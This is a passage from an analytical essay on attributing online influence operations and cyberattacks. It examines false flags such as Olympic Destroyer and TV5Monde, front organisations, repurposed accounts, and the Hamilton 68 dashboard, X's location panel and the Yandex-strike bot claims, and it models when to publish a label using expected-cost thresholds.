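| Known methods and reused code | Copying takes skill, though published reports describe many of them |
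| Servers and domains that the real operator controls | The forger would need access to them |
| Logins and devices in a platform's records | The forger would need the operator's own equipment, and cannot see what the platform has stored |
| Payments and contracts that several sources confirm | The forger would have to involve banks and other people, often over years |

The ranking depends on who is forging the evidence. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had taken over an Iranian group's infrastructure and used it for its own attacks. A capable intelligence service can therefore use even another group's servers.

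### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, hackers attacked the Winter Games in Pyeongchang with a computer virus that researchers named Olympic Destroyer. The attack was sabotage, not propaganda, but it is one of the best-documented cases of planted evidence. Within days, research teams had found features in the virus that analysts associated with Chinese, Russian and North Korean groups, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in the collection of cyber cases kept by the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated centre.

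The most convincing clue was in the virus's Rich header, which Microsoft's programming tools add to a file to record how it was built. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that the header was a 100% match for components used by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. It matched no other file in the database of Kaspersky, a Russian security company.

Kaspersky's researchers nevertheless had doubts, because the motives and methods they found while working at a compromised site in South Korea did not fit Lazarus. According to Kaspersky, they rechecked each feature of the fingerprint by hand and found that the features did not match the code. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* credits Kaspersky researcher Igor Soumenkov with noticing the mismatch. Kaspersky concluded on its research site, Securelist, that the attackers had deliberately copied the header from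 samples by Bluenoroff, a part of Lazarus.

As far as Kaspersky knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution. The attackers seem to have predicted that somebody would, so keeping a detection method secret is only a partial defence against imitation.

The forgery lasted about a month, but exposing it did not identify the culprit. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* describes many leads from similarities in the code but nothing conclusive. The Japan Times (2018) reported that Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, told reporters attribution was "getting impossible". In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers with a series of attacks, including this one. Kamluk underestimated what a government with intelligence and legal powers could find out, though he may have been right about investigators who have only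 the code.

### The "CyberCaliphate" at TV5Monde

On 8 April 2015 hackers forced the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, and it took 18 hours to resume full operations. They posted threats on its Facebook page in the name of the "CyberCaliphate", along with what they said were the identity cards and CVs of relatives of French soldiers fighting Islamic State. SecurityWeek reported that the authorities called the attack a likely "terrorist act". Gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* only three months earlier, so the claim was easy to believe.

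In June the French magazine *L'Express* reported that investigators suspected APT28, a hacking group that several governments have since tied to the GRU. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde* lists code typed in Cyrillic during Moscow business hours among the evidence. A forger could have faked both the Cyrillic and the hours, so they were a poor basis for replacing one suspect with another. Traces of malware from a known APT28 campaign were better evidence. France's cybersecurity agency had shared them, and *L'Express* took them to the security company Trend Micro.

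Trend Micro accepted in *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* (2015) that the traces showed an APT28 infection, but found no definite link between it and the April attack. It considered a false flag possible but "somewhat out of character" for the group. According to Packet Storm, Trend Micro's Ferguson thought two unrelated incidents more likely. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless reported that Trend Micro had corroborated the investigators' findings, so anyone counting sources would have treated the firm as a second confirmation despite its doubts.

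Trend Micro's caution was reasonable, but its best guess was wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* records an October 2018 British government statement about the attack. France named the GRU ten years after the attack, in its Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). The "out of character" argument was weak, because a group that imitates another will usually act out of character.

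Details of the intrusion fitted a professional operation better than a group of sympathisers. Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers, Not ISIS* reports that the attackers got into the station's network on 23 January, studied it and wrote malware specifically for it. French officials also warned Yves Bigot, the station's director, that the attackers were using jihadist posts to confuse attribution. Nobody has established why Russia chose this target or this disguise.

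### Russian followers in Alabama

The third case had no foreign state behind it. During the 2017 election for a US Senate seat in Alabama, thousands of Russian accounts suddenly began following the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, on Twitter, and national media noticed. A group of Democratic technology experts had been trying out deceptive tactics in the race. In an internal report, they boasted of "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" to make it seem that a Russian botnet (a network of automated accounts) was promoting Moore's campaign, according to a *New York Times* story that Pulse Uganda republished.

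Moore could not have prevented these accounts from following him, since anyone can follow a public account. The same followers would have appeared whether Russia wanted to help him, Russia wanted to embarrass him, or a domestic opponent had paid for them, so they were very weak evidence of a connection between Moore and Russia.

The *Times* exposed the scheme in December 2018, a year after the election, by obtaining the internal report rather than through forensic analysis. Its article, reproduced in a complaint to the election regulator, the FEC (2018), adds that the project was probably too small to affect the result. It also identifies one participant as the chief executive of New Knowledge, a security firm that had written a scathing account of Russia's operations. Coda Story observed that the revelations seemed to embolden people who dismiss Russian influence altogether.

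### False fronts and the people who work for them

A false flag points to the wrong operator. A false front hides the operator behind an outlet, institute or person that seems independent, and it can involve people who don't know they are part of an operation.

The Social Research Center, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed in October 2026, had real employees. Russian operators using the invented name Mia Clark hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman's (2026) *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region, and it published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. A detector that looks for stolen photographs, copied text or synchronised posting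 would find little to flag in staff like these.

The term "foreign-directed" fits such a researcher's assignments much better than it fits the researcher. An article that "Mia Clark" commissioned is foreign-directed even if the author never suspects it, but the author's own posts that evening about a bus strike are not. Her ignorance doesn't change who gave the orders, but it matters a great deal for blame, so an accurate label has to mention it, even if the result is as clumsy as "worked for a Russian-run front, apparently without knowing".

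The Russian state's role in the campaign is also uncertain. OpenAI placed the operators in Russia but, as Antoniuk reports, did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor. It found possible connections to Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's influence network. According to leaked documents that the journalism group Forbidden Stories reported on in February 2026, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken over Politology. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind the centre, so the evidence does not establish that the SVR directed these researchers' work.

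The same operators also used institutions that had never worked for them. They posed as education officials in Lima and emailed Peruvian schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators' reports, some schools complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the events appeared in the media, and one prompted a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. An analyst who looked only at a school's posts would see Peruvian teachers apparently promoting Bandera on their own initiative, and could mistake them for Ukrainian propagandists.

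Another front used the names of people it had not hired. In August 2026 OpenAI linked ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia to the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claimed to be in Israel. Its website had a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia and many articles copied from academic work, some under the wrong names. Fortune (2026) found that one listed author learned of her inclusion only when a reporter contacted her, and that other listed experts had died before the institute existed.

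The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the list included at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute rejected the accusations in a statement that carried no person's name.

A program that maps connections would link all these people to a Russian operation. But the operators created the link, just as Moore's opponents supplied his followers, so it isn't evidence about the people themselves. Before treating a connection as evidence against somebody, an analyst needs to know which side made it. A scholar who submits a paper to the institute has initiated contact, but that is still far short of working for Russia.

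### Accounts that change hands

Operators can also acquire a real account with its audience and history. In October 2026 Graphika described a Philippine culture account called Coolture, with more than 200,000 followers, that was dormant from 2022 to 2024. It now posts pro-China material and divisive content about American politics, some supporting Trump and some attacking him. Spamouflage accounts amplify its posts.

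Graphika describes the account as "purchased, hijacked, or otherwise repurposed". Tang (2026) reports in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* that Graphika could not determine which. The original owner may have had the account stolen, sold it without asking what the buyer wanted, or lost control of it in some other way. Publishing the account's name with the label "Chinese operation" would damage the owner's reputation in all three cases.

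The published evidence that somebody new runs the account is reasonably good. The account changed its subject after a long silence, and it takes contradictory positions that few sincere people hold at once. The evidence about who took over is weaker. Posts in every set of accounts Graphika examined contain full-width punctuation, the wide commas and full stops that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. This punctuation is easy to imitate, and millions of people with no connection to the Chinese government type on such keyboards. The amplification, like Moore's followers, comes from other accounts. A commercial buyer who sells posts to several clients would also explain the contradictory positions, but would explain the Spamouflage support less naturally.

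Labels on such accounts should carry dates. Coolture's posts from before 2022 may be genuine, and its followers presumably followed it for Philippine culture. Accounts can also change hands again, so an attribution that is correct in 2026 may be wrong a year later.

X could answer many of these questions from its own records, because a sudden change of email address, device and login location would suggest a new operator. But it might not be able to tell whether the account was sold or stolen without asking the original owner.

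### Operators who exaggerate

Some operators want people to know about them. On the eve of the 2018 American midterm elections, a website claiming to speak for the Internet Research Agency published a list of Instagram accounts that it said the agency had created. Facebook, which owns Instagram, had already blocked most of them. Facebook's security staff later used the term "perception hacking" for attempts to make people believe an operation is larger or more powerful than it is.

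An exaggerated claim of this kind can cause false attributions even when it is truthful about who is making it. Suppose an operation runs 100 accounts but publishes a list of 1,000, and the other 900 belong to real people who argue about politics. Anyone who accepts the list as a confession will be wrong about nine accounts in ten. DiResta warns researchers not to treat evidence of effort as evidence of impact, and recalls foreign campaigns that sounded alarming but had spent months "yelling into the void". Headlines about the size of those campaigns would have brought them attention that their posts had not.

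Operators also exaggerate in private, which is a harder problem for investigators. The people behind the Social Research Center used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI found that some of these reports inflated the operators' successes or credited them with events in which they had played no part. The operators presumably wanted to impress their managers and did not want to be caught. Even so, the reports provided useful information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

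The operators' claims included a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Others had already attributed both to Politology, so the claims might be evidence that Politology and the centre's operators are the same people. But one group might equally be taking credit for the other's work, or the operators might be taking credit for graffiti that angry Argentines painted on their own initiative.

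Internal documents are hard to forge, but they can easily contain lies, so a genuine one shows only what its author told superiors. OpenAI could at least confirm that the articles about the Peruvian schools existed. The claims in the Alabama report also need checking against outside evidence, because its writers had reason to impress whoever read it.

### How often to suspect a false flag

Nobody knows what share of operations are false flags. Microsoft's paper on attribution states that countries have run influence efforts designed to look like another country's, but gives no examples and no count. Documented cases are few, and two of the three above were primarily cyberattacks, but any accused government can easily suggest that somebody framed it.

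The earlier formula can estimate how likely a false flag is when there is no specific evidence of one. Suppose 2% of other operations copy state A's sign, and the analyst again starts with a 10% chance that A is responsible. After finding the sign, the chances are about 75% that A did it, 17% that an imitator did and 8% that the resemblance is accidental. The analyst should investigate the possibility of an imitator, but A is still much more likely to be responsible.

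The rate of imitation will vary by country. Russian methods are famous, and many people would benefit if Russia were blamed, so signs of Russian involvement deserve a larger discount than signs of involvement by a state that few people think about. The target matters too, because a forger has more reason to take trouble over an attack on an Olympic ceremony or a close election than over forty accounts praising a mine.

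Forging a whole operation consistently is much harder than forging one clue, which gives analysts a good reply to the claim that anyone could have planted anything. Kaspersky's researchers caught the false header because it didn't match the rest of the file or what they saw on site. Recorded Future suggested that code resembling several unrelated groups' work in a single virus may indicate a false flag. That test would miss a forger who carefully copied a single rival, and it can mislead because unrelated groups sometimes share code.

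The known false flags are the ones that failed. Technical work exposed the Olympic forgery within a month, but the Alabama scheme became known only because a newspaper obtained an internal report. A false flag that nobody exposes is recorded as the work of the state it framed. If a platform then adds the accounts to a takedown archive, researchers will train detectors on them as examples of that state's operations.

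## Labelling while events are still unfolding

Kaspersky's researchers needed about a month to expose the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, even with the virus itself to examine. People who label accounts during a war, an election or a breaking news story have hours and much less evidence. Login records, payments and internal documents seldom reach anyone that fast. An outsider can collect a hashtag count, a location notice or a traffic chart in an afternoon, and labellers can easily mistake whichever of these they have for a measurement of who runs an account.

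Corrections to labels published during an event tend to reach fewer people than the labels did. People are looking for news about the event when the label appears, but many have lost interest by the time someone checks it. Those who shared the label are also reluctant to share a correction that shows they were wrong.

### Waiting, flagging or passing

Tian and Rizoiu's detector can wait, flag or pass after each post, and an analyst with a suspicious account and a reporter on the phone has the same three choices. A public accusation does more harm than an entry in a review queue, so suppose that a wrong flag costs 9 points instead of 1, while a correct verdict still earns 1 and passing an operation account still costs 2. If p is the probability that the account belongs to an operation, the average scores are:

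flagging: p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

passing: (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p

Flagging beats passing only when p is above 10/13, or about 77%.

Now suppose the analyst can wait for one more observation, a sign that 90% of operation accounts show and 10% of organic accounts do. At p = 50%, passing immediately scores −0.5 on average and flagging scores −4. If the analyst waits, there is an even chance of seeing the sign. Seeing it raises p to 90%, and the analyst flags, for an average of 0. Not seeing it lowers p to 10%, and the analyst passes, for an average of 0.7. Waiting therefore scores 0.35, which is 0.85 better than the best immediate verdict. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

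| Probability now | Best verdict now | Score now | Score after one more observation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pass | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 50% | Pass | −0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 90% | Flag | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 99% | Flag | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Another observation has no value at 10% or 99%, because neither result would change the verdict. In the 90% row, the analyst is above the 77% threshold and would be right to flag if the only alternative were to pass, but waiting is better unless the delay loses more than 0.63 points. If each hour of delay loses 0.1 points, the analyst should wait up to about six hours for the next observation. On the eve of an election, an hour might lose 0.5 points, and the analyst should then wait little more than an hour.

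The observation also has to be new. A hundred more screenshots of one location notice leave the probability where it was.

Waiting can let an operation continue and give its operators time to delete evidence. Journalists invented by Iran, for example, kept publishing for more than a year without anyone flagging them. But an analyst who waits can still flag or pass later, and avoids publishing a label that cannot be recalled from everyone who read it.

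### Hamilton 68

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed, almost in real time, tweets from about 600 accounts linked to Russian influence efforts.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains how the team chose the accounts. It began with three networks of several thousand accounts each:

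- users at the centre of disinformation campaigns that ran in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik
- openly pro-Russian users, and the interconnected followers who tweeted the same themes
- apparent bots that boosted accounts linked to Russian operations, or that benefited from such boosting

The team then scored each account on how much it interacted with the rest of its network and how closely it resembled the accounts the network had started from. The full resemblance score took weeks or months to calculate, so the team trained a machine-learning model to approximate it. After a manual review of the final list, the dashboard began displaying the hashtags, topics and links that these accounts had used most in the past 48 hours, and those rising fastest.

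Nothing in this procedure tests whether a government runs an account. An American who admired Vladimir Putin and retweeted RT all day would have been a correct choice under the team's rules. The team acknowledged this in its methodology, which lists "patriotic" users with loose or no ties to the Russian government, and others who might not know they belonged to a pro-Russian network. The team put the list's accuracy at 98% or better, meaning that up to 12 accounts might not be relevant to the network. A reader could easily take the 98% figure to mean that 98% of the accounts worked for Russia.

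Many reporters read the dashboard as a list of Russian accounts. The Daily Dot, an online news site, acknowledges that it published three of the many resulting stories, which described Russia exploiting American news events such as the Parkland school shooting. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A hashtag is climbing on the dashboard.
2. The accounts on the dashboard are Russian.
3. Russia is therefore pushing the hashtag.

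The second step was wrong for many of the accounts, and the conclusion needed a comparison with other Twitter users, which the dashboard did not offer. Suppose the 600 accounts used a hashtag 10 times in one 48-hour period and 60 times in the next, a rise of 500%. Any 600 Americans who tweet about politics might produce the same rise after a school shooting. The Alliance itself warned that the dashboard did not track a hashtag's spread across Twitter.

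Reports of foreign involvement in #ReleaseTheMemo, a 2018 campaign to publish a Republican memo about FBI surveillance, were partly true but could still mislead. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, Twitter's later data contain more than 5,000 uses of the hashtag by accounts that the company tied to foreign information operations. But the Alliance judged at the time that Russian-linked accounts "likely represented a very, very small percentage" of the activity. The foreign accounts' participation is poor evidence that they started the campaign or had much effect on it.

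Twitter identified the accounts on the list and found that 36 of the 644 (5.6%) were registered in Russia. According to an email attributed to Yoel Roth, later the company's head of trust and safety, the accounts were neither Russian nor bots. The list included Dave Shestokas, a lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution. The public learned of the review only in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published material from Twitter's internal files.

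The figure of 36 does not settle how many of the accounts Russian state operators ran. Russian operators often hid their location, so some of the other 608 accounts could have been theirs, and a person who registered in Moscow does not necessarily work for the state. Even so, the makers agree with Twitter that many of the accounts were not in Russia.

They also reply that they never called all of the accounts Russian, and the record supports them. The original methodology states that Russia did not directly control every account, and a later clarification explained that some belonged to real users and many were outside Russia. The Alliance blames journalists, pundits and lawmakers for leaving this out, and says it disputed a claim that a hashtag campaign supporting the broadcaster Laura Ingraham had Russian origins. Clint Watts, one of the founders, told BuzzFeed in February 2018 that he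 was "not convinced on this bot thing".

This defence works better against the charge of lying than against the charge of designing a misleading tool. The methodology's opening lines describe a dashboard that "tracks Russian influence operations on Twitter", and a reporter on deadline was more likely to use that description than the list of exceptions further down.

Secrecy made the error harder to correct. The team withheld the account names because it didn't want to accuse even one person wrongly, and because exposed accounts would have changed their behaviour. Both reasons are sensible, but the people on the list could not object and outsiders could not check it. With no accounts named, suspicion fell on everyone who used the hashtags.

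The Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018. Its successor, Hamilton 2.0, follows only publicly identifiable official and state-backed accounts, so users no longer have to infer who is behind them. It also carries a warning in bold against assuming that everything it displays is connected to state propaganda.

### X's location panel

X launched its "About this account" panel worldwide on the weekend of 22 November 2025. The panel showed the country or region where an account was "based" and the app store or app through which it had "connected". Michigan Public noted that X did not define either term.

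X inferred location mainly from IP addresses, which identify the network a device uses to reach the internet. That network is usually near the user, but it can be far away if the user has a VPN or a foreign SIM card that sends data through the card's home country.

X's own statements should have discouraged anyone from relying on the panel that weekend. The panel carried a disclaimer that recent travel could affect the result. According to Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S*, X removed the information about where accounts had been created within hours, and Nikita Bier, its head of product, conceded that this information was "not 100% for old accounts" and that there were "a few rough edges". The panel listed the verified account of the American author Hank Green as being in Japan. Three NBC journalists found that it listed places they had recently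 visited.

*A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Bier promised on the Sunday that an upgrade would bring accuracy to "nearly 99.99%". Even at that rate, 10,000 in every 100 million accounts would show the wrong location, and the errors would be concentrated among travellers, VPN users and people whose local network had collapsed.

The last group included many people in Gaza. They often relied on donated eSIMs (downloadable SIM cards), some of which sent their traffic through Europe. Relatives or friends abroad also posted from some people's accounts because connections in Gaza were so bad.

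On 23 November, Israel's foreign ministry posted a screenshot of Motasem Dalloul's panel and said his 196,900 followers were "being lied to". It then called reporting from Gaza fake and unreliable. The ministry had treated a network location as a physical location, inferred from it that Dalloul was lying, and extended the accusation from one journalist to reporting from Gaza in general.

The first of these steps was already weak. Suppose that every impostor account appeared to be abroad, and that half of all genuine Gaza accounts did too because of eSIMs or helpers. A foreign location would then be only twice as likely for an impostor as for a genuine account, so someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that Dalloul was an impostor should have raised it to about 18%.

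That same Sunday, Dalloul posted a video of himself among tents and ruined buildings and asked whether anyone recognised them as Polish. His panel also listed the British app store, and in a video on the Monday he explained that he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, to take a master's degree in London. Requesting a live video before publishing would have taken almost no effort and settled the matter within hours.

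Middle East Eye reported that other users had meanwhile circulated doctored or AI-generated pictures of Dalloul in Poland, so the correction had to counter fake evidence as well as the original post.

Images supposedly showing that the US Department of Homeland Security's account was based in Tel Aviv went viral on the Friday, and X suspended the location panel that night. Anyone who checked afterwards would have found no location for the department, which was consistent with both Bier's denial and a rumour that X had hidden the evidence.

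The department replied on Saturday with a puzzled Trump meme and did not deny the claim outright until Sunday. Bier then added that the department's account had connected only from American IP addresses since its creation. X's records could show whether this was true, but nobody outside the company could check them. When asked about the episode, X's chatbot, Grok, responded as if X had really displayed the Tel Aviv location because of a glitch.

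The panel also exposed a good deal of deception. An account called MAGA NATION, with more than 400,000 followers and "America First" in its profile, was based in a non-EU country in Eastern Europe. An account using the name and picture of the White House press secretary, with 168,000 followers, was listed as being in Hong Kong. The digital investigator Benjamin Strick found several accounts in Thailand that were supposedly run by Trump-supporting women, and some of them soon disappeared.

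Quiroz-Gutierrez found no evidence that foreign states were behind these newly exposed accounts, and the panel cannot show that an account based abroad is state-run. A foreign fan account may not be deceptive at all. The Ivanka Trump page in Nigeria disclaimed any affiliation with her. X permits fan accounts but suspended this one without making clear which rule it had broken.

Emerson Brooking, of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, worried that the panel would become "a convenient foil to dismiss any account that we disagree with". The panel's errors matter much less to someone like Linvill, who consulted it only about supposed Scots he already suspected, because a wrong location cannot be what first leads him to accuse an account.

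### The strikes on Yandex

Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centres in Sasovo on 8 October 2026, the Kaluga region on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October, according to *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026). A public chart from Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, then showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to about 0.4% of its recent peak.

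The chart was genuine, but it counted requests to web pages, mostly from the crawlers that index pages for Yandex's search engine. Readers took "bot" to mean a fake social media account. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, blames the story's spread on this confusion and on wishful thinking. Cloudflare could hardly have counted social bots, since they are built to pass as human.

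Within a day of the third strike, users on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Germany's AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump. Six of the most widely shared posts together drew 6.3 million views. One placed Reform UK's logo beside the Cloudflare chart, which contained no data about the party. Other users shared graphs showing a drop in posts on X containing "Free Palestine" or "Genocide". Some of those graphs included an incomplete day, according to researchers cited in i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026). The total for an incomplete day can look like a sharp drop even when people are posting at their usual rate.

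The claim used silence as evidence, whereas detection usually relies on activity. The reasoning was that if a party's supporters went quiet when a Russian data centre burned, they must have been Russian. A genuine supporter who spent that Sunday away from their phone could therefore have been counted as evidence.

Politicians adopted the claim quickly. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted an unsourced chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%, adding "if confirmed". The next day *Le Parisien* repeated the claim under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity. On 12 October President Zelenskyy told a conference in Warsaw that there were fewer bots and that it was "pretty clear" where they had come from. Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections, according to *Ukrainian drones hit three of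 Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* (Vivdych, 2026).

Graphika tested the claim by counting posts. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in the AfD-related communities it tracks published 40,365 posts. A week earlier, 1,037 accounts had published 42,040. This was a 4% drop, whereas the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities named in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters.

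The post count swung by up to 38%, so it could not have revealed the loss of a few dozen trolls. The number of accounts is more informative. If 100 of the 1,037 accounts had been Russian-run and had fallen silent, the total should have dropped by about 100 unless other accounts replaced them, but it dropped by 15. Graphika's data therefore rule out a mass disappearance of accounts around the AfD, but they cannot show that no Russian operation was there before or after the strikes.

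*No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops* (Fornusek, 2026) reports that Poland's state research network, NASK, also found no significant decrease in activity by disinformation accounts between 30 September and 11 October. Tomasz Siemoniak, the Polish minister who coordinates the secret services, claimed that the internal security agency had told him of a "radical decline" in Russian bots, but the government published no data to support this.

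Vivdych (2026) reports in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* that LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, found that Russia-linked networks had kept their weekly rhythm. Roman Osadchuk, LetsData's head of threat intelligence, saw a moderate weekend dip in posts and comments from both real users and bots, but regarded it as a coincidence. He suggested that technical trouble at an influence contractor, a less productive weekend shift or ordinary fluctuation could explain it.

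Researchers corrected this story much faster than the Hamilton 68 one. Some objected on 12 October, and Graphika published its counts a day later. Anyone could check what the Cloudflare chart measured. Graphika had been tracking the communities for months, so it already had data from earlier Sundays. An investigator who starts collecting after an event has no such baseline and often cannot build one.

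Holnburger notes that EU law gives researchers a route to platform data, but that the procedures suit planned projects, are often slow and frequently end in refusal. DiResta (2026) observes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that much of the apparent confirmation consisted of people describing how social media felt.

Later studies suggest that activity did change, but elsewhere. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, examined 26 topics on Ukrainian Facebook and Telegram from 6 to 12 October. Messages from accounts that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour fell by 83.6% on 8 October and by 42.6% on 12 October, according to the Ukrainian news site Texty.org.ua (2026). On 10 and 11 October, they were above their level on the 7th. They did not fall sharply after the Kaluga strike, which only damaged the data centre.

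According to *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026), the Ukrainian group CAT-UA reported in November that pro-Kremlin messaging on three of the five topics it tracked had fallen on 8 and 11 October. Graphika had also seen its clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces.

An 83.6% fall is hard to dismiss as noise, and activity did not fall after the partial damage at Kaluga, which fits the idea that shutdowns interrupted some networks. But the government's study covers only seven days, and the first fall came on the third, so there are too few earlier data to show how much these accounts normally vary. Ukraine also carried out the strikes and has an interest in their success. The strikes disrupted ordinary services across Russia too, so some of the drop in activity in Russian-speaking spaces may have come from ordinary people who could not get online. Comparing the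 suspicious accounts with ordinary Russian-speaking users, over the same days and several earlier weeks, would help separate the two explanations.

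## What institutions gain and lose by attributing

Ukraine's government hoped its strikes had silenced Russian bots, and one of its own agencies produced some of the evidence that they had. Most institutions that publish attributions have some stake in the conclusion, which affects how much evidence they require before publishing.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a label is correct, L the cost of publishing a wrong label, and M the cost of staying silent about a real operation. Publishing loses (1 − p)L on average and silence loses pM. Publishing is therefore the better choice when (1 − p)L is smaller than pM, which means when

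p > L ÷ (L + M)

If a wrong label does nine times as much harm as a missed operation (L = 9, M = 1), the threshold is 90%.

L and M each measure how much worse a wrong decision is than the right one, so the rule also explains the 40% threshold of the detector that can wait, flag or pass. Flagging an organic account changes the detector's reward from +1 to −1, so L is 2. Passing an operation account changes it from +1 to −2, so M is 3, and 2 ÷ (2 + 3) is 40%. Whoever chose those rewards made missing an operation one and a half times as bad as flagging an ordinary user, perhaps without noticing.

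Institutions rarely bear the whole of L, because most of it falls on the person or country they accuse. An institution that bears a tenth of L and all of M has a threshold of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 47%. Suppose it publishes ten labels that are each 60% likely to be right. On average, four are wrong and cause 36 points of harm in total, while the six correct ones prevent 6. The institution bears only 3.6 of the 36 points and gets the full benefit of the 6, so it gains 2.4 points while the public has a net loss of 30.

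Publishing can also bring a gain whether or not the attribution is correct, such as press coverage or a new customer. If g is that gain, and l and m are the institution's own shares of L and M, the threshold becomes (l − g) ÷ (l + m). If publishing brings a penalty instead, such as offending an ally, g is negative.

| l | m | g | Publishes when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 47% |
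| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 21% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.2 | Never |

The institution in the last row does not publish an attribution even when it is certain, because publishing would harm it more than the missed operation does. An institution whose gain from publicity exceeds its share of L will publish any attribution, however uncertain.

### Reasons to speak and reasons to stay silent

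A platform that announces a takedown looks vigilant, and it can choose to publicize operations that suit its owner. But it also admits that fake accounts got in, which gives it a reason to say nothing. The Press Herald published an analysis that found 86 accounts linked to China, Iran and Russia still active on X. Of these, 81 were linked to China, and most of those posed as North Americans.

Governments gain when their critics turn out to be foreign. In May 2026 the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said of the local opposition to data centres that "it's not organic and local", according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Governments also have an incentive not to attribute operations that they or their partners run. DiResta and her colleagues at Stanford investigated covert influence campaigns run by contractors linked to the Pentagon, along with networks linked to Saudi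 Arabia and Egypt, both American partners. The State Department seems very unlikely to publish a list of the same operations.

A firm that sells monitoring has a commercial incentive to find campaigns, and it may be reluctant to report a covert campaign run by one of its own clients. But these firms also depend on a reputation for accuracy, and some publish findings that are bad for business. Graphika, which tracks arguments about data centres across several platforms, had found almost no organised foreign campaigns by June 2026. Its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation" (*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*).

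News organisations bear a small part of L if they attribute a claim to somebody else, and a dramatic headline attracts readers. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reported that earlier Chinese campaigns on the subject had failed to catch on and that organic opposition was "very real". A reader who saw only the headline would have believed the opposite. News organisations can also err by ignoring an operation that has no audience, because a failed campaign makes a dull story even if it reveals a method that will work next time.

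Political parties want the other side's supporters to look foreign and their own to look genuine. Democratic operatives tried to make Republican supporters look foreign in Alabama, and many misreadings of Hamilton 68 hurt Republicans. In September 2025 Laura Loomer asked X to put country tags on accounts. She had spent years calling such interventions censorship, according to Techdirt's *How MAGA Killed Foreign Influence Research* (2025).

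### The American data-centre dispute

All of these incentives were at work in 2026, when Americans were arguing about the data centres that power AI. At the centre of the dispute was a real Chinese operation, the ChatGPT group that OpenAI banned and then described in June. The group was probably a team at a private Chinese technology company. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes how its members asked for comic strips based on a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting about a power grid operator's capacity auction, in which the operator buys generating capacity for future years. A set of probably fake accounts posted the comics on X beside links to real news stories, under hashtags such as #capacityauction. "The debate existed already," OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters, and he saw no sign that the operation had influenced it.

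The Canadian investor and *Shark Tank* star Kevin O'Leary had already gone much further by the time OpenAI published. O'Leary leads the Stratos Project, a data-centre complex planned for Box Elder County, Utah, which originally covered 40,000 acres. County commissioners voted for it on 4 May, after protesters shouted "Shame!" at them. A week later he told a Fox Business programme that two Utah organisations, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consultancy Elevate Strategies, were "cells" and that the Chinese Communist Party was at work.

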